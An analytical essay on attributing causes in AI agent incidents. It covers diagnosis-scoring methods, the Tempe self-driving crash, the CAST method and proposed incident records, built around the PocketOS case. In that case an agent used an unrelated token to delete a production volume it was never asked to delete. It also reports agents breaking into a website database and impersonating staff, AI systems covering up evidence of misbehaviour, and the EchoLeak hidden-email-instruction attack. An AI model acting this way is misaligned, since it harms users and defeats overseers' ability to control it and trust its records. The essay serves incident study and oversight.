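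*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores diagnoses without using labels. A diagnosing model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the state just before that step, make the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. They also replay the agent's own action five times as a placebo, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without help. If four of the five corrected runs succeed and one of the five placebo runs does, the diagnosis scores 80 − 20 = 60 points.

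Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models tested on 62 failures, averaging 51.3 points, but its lead over the others was small enough to be due to chance. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Models that were good at explaining a failure afterwards weren't necessarily good at preventing one. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosis but scored 14.5 points lower on the same runs when it had to watch the agent and intervene in time.

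Canale and Soulis point out that an effective repair need not be at the root cause, since a good action at step 40 can rescue a run that went wrong at step 10. Jin and colleagues address this by defining the root cause as the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. *CausalFlow* (2026) instead gives a score of 1 to every step where at least one replacement turns the failure into a success, so several steps can share the top score, as the four factors at PocketOS do. Choosing the earliest step breaks such ties by convention, but doesn't show that it mattered more than the others.

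In disputes between developers and deployers, these methods are limited mainly by which causes they can identify. Jin and colleagues consider only the model's actions as possible causes. Applied to PocketOS, their method might identify the step where the agent used the token or the one where it requested the deletion. It could not identify the token's permissions, the missing approval or Railway's lack of a delay, because none of those was an action by the model.

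AutoTriage, the system in *Verifying the Verifiers*, comes closer to assigning responsibility. It investigates failed programming tasks and decides whether the agent or the task itself was at fault. Its best version agreed with human reviewers almost as well as they agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.833 compared with 0.929). Weaker judge models consistently blamed defects in the task for the agent's own failures and constructed plausible defences of its actions. A company that used one of these weaker models to review its incidents would tend to clear its own model and blame the surroundings.

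## Accident investigation and a fuller incident record

Programs that search an agent's run for the decisive mistake can't find a missing rule or a badly designed platform. Investigators of plane, rail and road accidents routinely look for such causes, usually without being able to replay the accident. Many of their methods would suit AI incidents if somebody collected the necessary evidence.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

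On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake, but kept looking down at a phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its report in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before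 the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms, so it sounded an alert with only 0.2 seconds left. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because of the phone. It then listed contributing factors:

- Uber assessed safety risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The NTSB attributed all of this to a poor safety culture.
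- Herzberg, who was impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk.
- Arizona's transport department did not oversee automated vehicle testing sufficiently.

This format still names the person closest to the accident first, and anyone who reads only the opening sentence learns nothing about Uber. But the NTSB addressed all six of its new recommendations to organisations. Two went to the federal road safety agency, two to the state of Arizona, one to an association of motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. The NTSB evidently did not think that addressing the probable cause was the best way to prevent a repeat.

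The report also includes a counterfactual test in which Volvo, which had an interest in the result, simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own emergency braking switched on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph before hitting her in the other three.

Prosecutors charged only the driver. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, without giving detailed reasons. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms. Vasquez was seriously at fault, so this isn't a pure case of Elish's moral crumple zone. But another company could learn little from the criminal case alone beyond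 the need to hire more attentive drivers.

### Defences with holes

The psychologist James Reason described an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, meaning mistakes by the people closest to the accident, such as Vasquez's distraction. Others are latent conditions that somebody created earlier. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one about five months before the crash, and its supervisors rarely looked at the recordings that would have shown operators using their phones.

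The Swiss cheese model is easy to apply, and it discourages investigators from stopping at the last mistake. It works less well when the defences depend on one another. Uber's engineers accepted a one-second delay in braking because they expected the operator to react, while the operator had driven the same route many times and had grown used to the system handling it. The delay also worked as the engineers intended, so it was not a hole in the usual sense.

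### CAST, step by step

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who investigated the Therac-25 overdoses, developed a method that handles such cases better, called Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST). Her 2019 handbook sets it out in five parts. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, a program or a government agency, acts on something, receives feedback and chooses its next action based on its picture of the situation. That picture may be wrong even if every component works.

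1. **Assemble the basic information.** Investigators decide what belongs to the system, name the hazard and write down the constraints that should have prevented it. They then describe the events without assigning blame, and list the questions those events raise. At Tempe, one constraint would be that somebody or something must brake in time for a person in the road.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who controlled what and what feedback they received. For Tempe it would include the driving software, the operator, Uber's supervisors and managers, the state and the federal road safety agency.
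3. **Examine each controller.** Starting nearest the loss, investigators ask what each one was responsible for, what it did and why that seemed reasonable at the time. They would ask Vasquez about the phone, but they would also ask Uber's managers why they thought one operator was enough.
4. **Look for flaws in the structure as a whole.** These include poor communication, a weak safety culture and changes that made the system less safe over time. Uber removed the second operator without fully replacing what that person contributed.
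5. **Recommend improvements.** Each change needs somebody responsible for it and a way to check whether it worked.

CAST has no step for choosing a root cause. Leveson also warns investigators against phrases such as "failed to" and "should have", which judge a decision by information that the person may not have had. Amazon's five whys follow one chain of answers, whereas step 3 of CAST requires investigators to examine every controller. Investigators applying that step to PocketOS would immediately include Railway, because it controlled whether a deletion took effect, although the AI Incident Database gave it no role.

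CAST takes a lot of work because investigators need interviews and internal documents. Two teams might also reasonably draw different control structures. And it doesn't rank the causes it finds, so a company with a limited budget has to choose among the recommendations in some other way.

Carl Macrae, who studies safety in organisations, reviewed the published investigations of the Tempe crash and found 24 sources of risk. His 2022 article in *Risk Analysis* groups them into five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. The software's difficulty with Herzberg's path is a technological example, and Uber's weak oversight of its operators is an organisational one. Epistemic risks concern what people know about the system and how they could find out more. Uber had this kind of problem because it recorded its operators but seldom watched the recordings.

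All 24 sources on Macrae's list come from a single accident, so they don't show which sources are most common, and accidents involving a chatbot or coding agent may have others. The list is most useful as a checklist. An investigator who has found several technological causes but no organisational ones probably has more to find.

### What to record about an agent

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt these ideas to AI. They distinguish three kinds of cause:

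- **System factors** are part of how developers built the agent, such as its training data, standing instructions and harness.
- **Contextual factors** come from the task and its surroundings, such as a vague request or a tool with excessive permissions.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

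Cognitive errors come last in the chain, and the other factors help produce them. At PocketOS, the decision to delete the volume would be a cognitive error and the overly powerful token would be a contextual factor, so someone classifying the incident could record both.

Getting enough evidence to apply these categories is difficult. Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories show that Copilot's filters missed the attack, but not whether Copilot misidentified the hidden instructions as the user's own or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To tell which happened, investigators would need the logs, the model's written reasoning and a history of changes to the filters.

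Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to identify the exact model and system version, the relevant settings and the tools the agent could use. Companies would keep the more sensitive material and share it with investigators who ask for it. That material includes the complete inputs and outputs of the model and each part of the harness, and records of how the agent got access to each tool.

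Much of that material soon disappears. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. If the 30-day period applied to the PocketOS agent, Anthropic's copy of the run could have been gone by 24 May 2026, a month after the deletion. A duty to preserve records therefore has to begin as soon as someone reports an incident.

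METR's proposal of 28 July 2026 focuses on why models misbehave. As The Decoder describes it, companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The researchers would establish what conditions the agent was in, which safeguards were in force and how its reasoning changed. They would also ask whether the agent deceived anyone and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could then look for the behaviour's origins in training.

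In a full investigation, investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was narrower, and Redwood Research notes that it did not try to confirm the claims in OpenAI's own report, which the investigators had not seen before publication. A good record would therefore keep OpenAI's findings separate from those of the investigators.

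*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives another reason for follow-up tests. A harmful action doesn't by itself establish misalignment, because the model may have acted for benign reasons. Researchers who have investigated alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. The PocketOS agent, for example, may have misunderstood which volume it was deleting. Its later "confession" can't establish whether it did, but repeated runs with a clearer label on the volume might.

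Sidhu and colleagues offer the most practical proposal, a reporting form. Reporters describe what the system did without explaining why, then record causes in a separate section where they can tick several boxes. The options include the model, the wider system, the deployment context, user behaviour, organisational context and "unknown". Reporters mark facts such as dates and economic damage as known, estimated or unknown, and can correct an initial report later.

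However, the form appears to require the model's name and version but leaves the deployment configuration optional. At PocketOS, the model's name was public from the start, while the approval setting is still missing. A form that allows this gap will tend to produce records with more detail about the model than about everything around it.

### A record with room for several causes

These proposals can be combined into one record:

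| Field | What it holds | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Parties by role | Developer, upstream provider, deployer, user, infrastructure supplier, regulator and people harmed | The EU AI Act's roles, widened by CAST's control structure |
| Actions and omissions | What each party did, did not do and knew at the time | CAST and the NTSB's Tempe report |
| Versions | Exact model, harness, standing instructions and settings | Ezell and colleagues; Sidhu and colleagues |
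| Permissions | What the agent could reach, and how it obtained each key | Ezell and colleagues |
| Safeguards | Whether each one worked, failed or was absent | Reason's model |
| Counterfactual tests | What somebody reran, what they changed and how many times | METR's proposal and Volvo's simulations |
| Causes | Every factor that made a difference, with no mention of fault | Sidhu and colleagues, with Macrae's list as a check |
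| Strength of evidence | Known, estimated, disputed or unknown | Sidhu and colleagues, with "disputed" added |
| Supplier of evidence | Who provided each fact, their interest in it and anything they withheld | METR's practice on redactions |
| Who could prevent a repeat | A named party, a specific change and whether it has happened | CAST and the NTSB's recommendations |

The record should state how strong the evidence is and who supplied it for each entry, not once for the whole record, because a single company's account can be reliable about one fact and self-serving about another. It can handle redactions as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) did. Anthropic could remove non-public information from that review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether any findings depended on it.

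Two people would code the causes independently. For each factor, they would judge whether the harm would have been avoided or smaller without it, and they could answer "unknown". If they disagreed, the record would show both answers instead of an average or a negotiated one. They would not assign blame, which a court or regulator could record later in a separate section.

"Unknown" has to be an acceptable answer when investigators attribute an incident. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* publishes accounts of agents' activity that outsiders have reconstructed from traces on the public internet. One from October 2026 describes what may be agents searching archives of old newspapers, and lists both the model and the operator as unknown. This is less satisfying than naming a culprit, but other investigators can build on it without first having to discard a guess.

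### The PocketOS record

The public accounts of PocketOS's nine-second deletion fill in more of the record than one might expect:

| Field | Entry | Evidence | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Anthropic (upstream provider), Anysphere (developer), PocketOS (deployer), Railway (infrastructure supplier), rental firms and renters (harmed) | Known | Crane and Railway |
| Instruction | A routine job in the staging environment; exact wording unknown | Partly known | Crane |
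| Agent's actions | Met a login error, found a token in an unrelated file and deleted a volume | Known | Crane |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Known | Crane |
| Harness | Cursor; version unknown | Partly known | Crane |
| Token's permissions | Allowed deletion of storage | Known | Crane and Railway |
| Availability of a narrower token | Crane says none existed, Railway says one did | Disputed | Crane and Railway |
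| Safeguard: human approval | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody |
| Safeguard: written rules | Failed | Known | Crane |
| Safeguard: 48-hour delay | Absent for requests through the API | Known | Railway |
| Safeguard: off-site backups | Worked, after a delay | Known | Crane and Railway |
| Counterfactual tests | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody |
| Complete log of the run | Unknown whether anyone kept one | Unknown | Nobody |

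Anysphere and Anthropic supplied none of these entries, though they were best placed to fill several of the gaps. Anysphere could presumably say which approval settings its product offered that day, and either company could have rerun the task.

The causes need one column for the deletion and another for the lost weekend:

| Factor | Cause of the deletion? | Cause of the weekend's disruption? |
|---|---|---|
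| The agent's unrequested deletion | Yes | Yes |
| A token that allowed more than managing domains | Yes | Yes |
| Railway's immediate execution of the request | Yes | Yes |
| No requirement for approval | Unknown | Unknown |
| A tendency specific to this model | Unknown | Unknown |
| Backups that appeared to be gone | No | Yes |
| Slow contact between Crane and Railway | No | Yes |
| No recent copy held outside Railway | No | Yes |

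Two careful coders would probably agree on most of this table but might well differ on approval. One could answer "yes", reasoning that a person who saw the request would have stopped it. The other could point out that people approve nearly everything, and that nobody knows whether someone approved this request too. Publishing both answers would show readers which fact is missing.

The table also separates the deletion request, which was certainly a cause, from the question of whether Claude Opus 4.6 is especially prone to making such requests, which is still unanswered.

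The last field lists what each party could change:

- Railway could delay deletions through its API, and has done so. It could also offer tokens limited to a single kind of task.
- Anysphere could make Cursor ask before it uses a key from outside the task. Whether it has is unknown.
- Anthropic could train its models to stop and ask when a login fails. Whether this incident led it to do so is also unknown.
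- PocketOS could keep production keys off its computers and store a recent backup with another supplier.

None of these entries is a judgment about who was to blame. Crane could still argue that Anysphere's advertising was misleading, and Anysphere could reply that PocketOS stored a dangerous key carelessly, but both would be arguing from the same list of facts.

### Logs in interested hands

The parties with the best evidence about an incident usually have the most to lose from it. A vendor could release only the part of a log that shows a customer's mistake, and a customer could leave out the setting it changed. METR also warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and it wants developers to protect the tools that record agents' actions as security-critical infrastructure. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs so that any unauthorised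 change is detectable, though this doesn't help if a company never made the records.

Sometimes two parties to an incident can check each other's accounts. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how Trajectory Labs, which evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, where they tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they twice found their way back to the original. Both organisations published accounts in November, and Trajectory's included a lapse in its own oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

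Neely thinks each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish. This is plausible, and it resembles what happened between Crane and Railway. But both organisations are small, the agents harmed nobody and neither organisation faced a large lawsuit. This incentive is also absent when one company holds every role, as OpenAI did.

Investigators need access that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. The NTSB can issue subpoenas. It lets manufacturers and operators contribute technical expertise, but keeps their lawyers and insurers out of the investigation. No American agency has an equivalent role for AI. Arnold and Llerena, quoted in Common Dreams, want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR.

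Voluntary access has improved in the meantime. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October 2026 Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for similar access at other companies, since many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it isn't a neutral advocate, but the advice of 27 June at OpenAI is good evidence for its point, because an evaluator who saw only the finished model would never have learned of that advice. However, a company can withdraw access it granted voluntarily, and is most likely to do so after an incident that embarrasses it.

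### Candour and lawsuits

McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own incident records, but eight years later few do. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) says companies don't share incidents because of the legal risk. A frank account of why a product hurt someone is useful to the company's engineers, but the company may have to give it to the other side in a lawsuit.

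McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That should make products safer, but outsiders would learn almost nothing, and a company could repeat a mistake that its competitor had quietly fixed. McGregor suggests that governments start with security incidents, where sharing is already normal.

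Aviation protects people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has run a system that takes reports from pilots and others and removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. According to Wei and Heim, the FAA has also set up at least eight voluntary programmes for groups such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers. They suggest that governments may need separate systems to hold companies accountable.

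Protecting reports could leave injured people without evidence. American law on patient safety avoids much of this problem by protecting the analysis that a hospital prepares for a safety organisation, but not the patient's medical records. Similarly, claimants can't use the NTSB's reports in a suit for damages, but they can use factual material that its investigators gathered. An AI law could likewise keep a company's candid discussion of why its agent deleted a database out of court, while leaving the logs, settings and permissions available to the customer who lost the data.

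### Hindsight and long lists

Anyone who codes an incident already knows how it ended, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. In a 1991 study, Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases, changing only whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

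Two coders who both know the outcome may agree on the same unfair judgement. It helps more to record what each party knew on each date, and to have coders assess a decision before they read what followed. For the Hugging Face incident, coders could first read only the information OpenAI's responders had on 27 June, then say what they would have advised. They would still know that something had gone wrong, because they had been asked to code an incident. Leaving blame out of the coding limits the harm from errors, since a mistaken "yes" under causes doesn't accuse anyone of carelessness.

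A long list of causes can also help every party avoid responsibility. If eight factors contributed, each party can blame the other seven, and a company may welcome a record that lists its own decision as one of many causes. The Tempe report partly supports this worry. It described Uber's failings in detail, but only Vasquez was prosecuted.

The prosecutor cleared Uber eight months before the NTSB published its list, so the list can't have influenced that decision. Without the list, though, the public would have known much less about Uber's part in the crash. The NTSB also follows up its recommendations and publishes whether each recipient has acted. It can't compel recipients to act, but the Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it. The last field of an AI incident record could require the same kind of reply from every party. Railway's entry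 would show a completed change, while Anysphere's and Anthropic's would stay open until they replied.

The remaining objection is that the full record takes too much work. No one will interview staff and rerun models for every wrong answer from a chatbot, and a form this long would deter the users and small businesses whose reports matter most. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A short first report, even with many unknowns, would be enough for most cases. The full record makes sense for serious incidents and for minor ones that keep happening with the same model, harness or platform.
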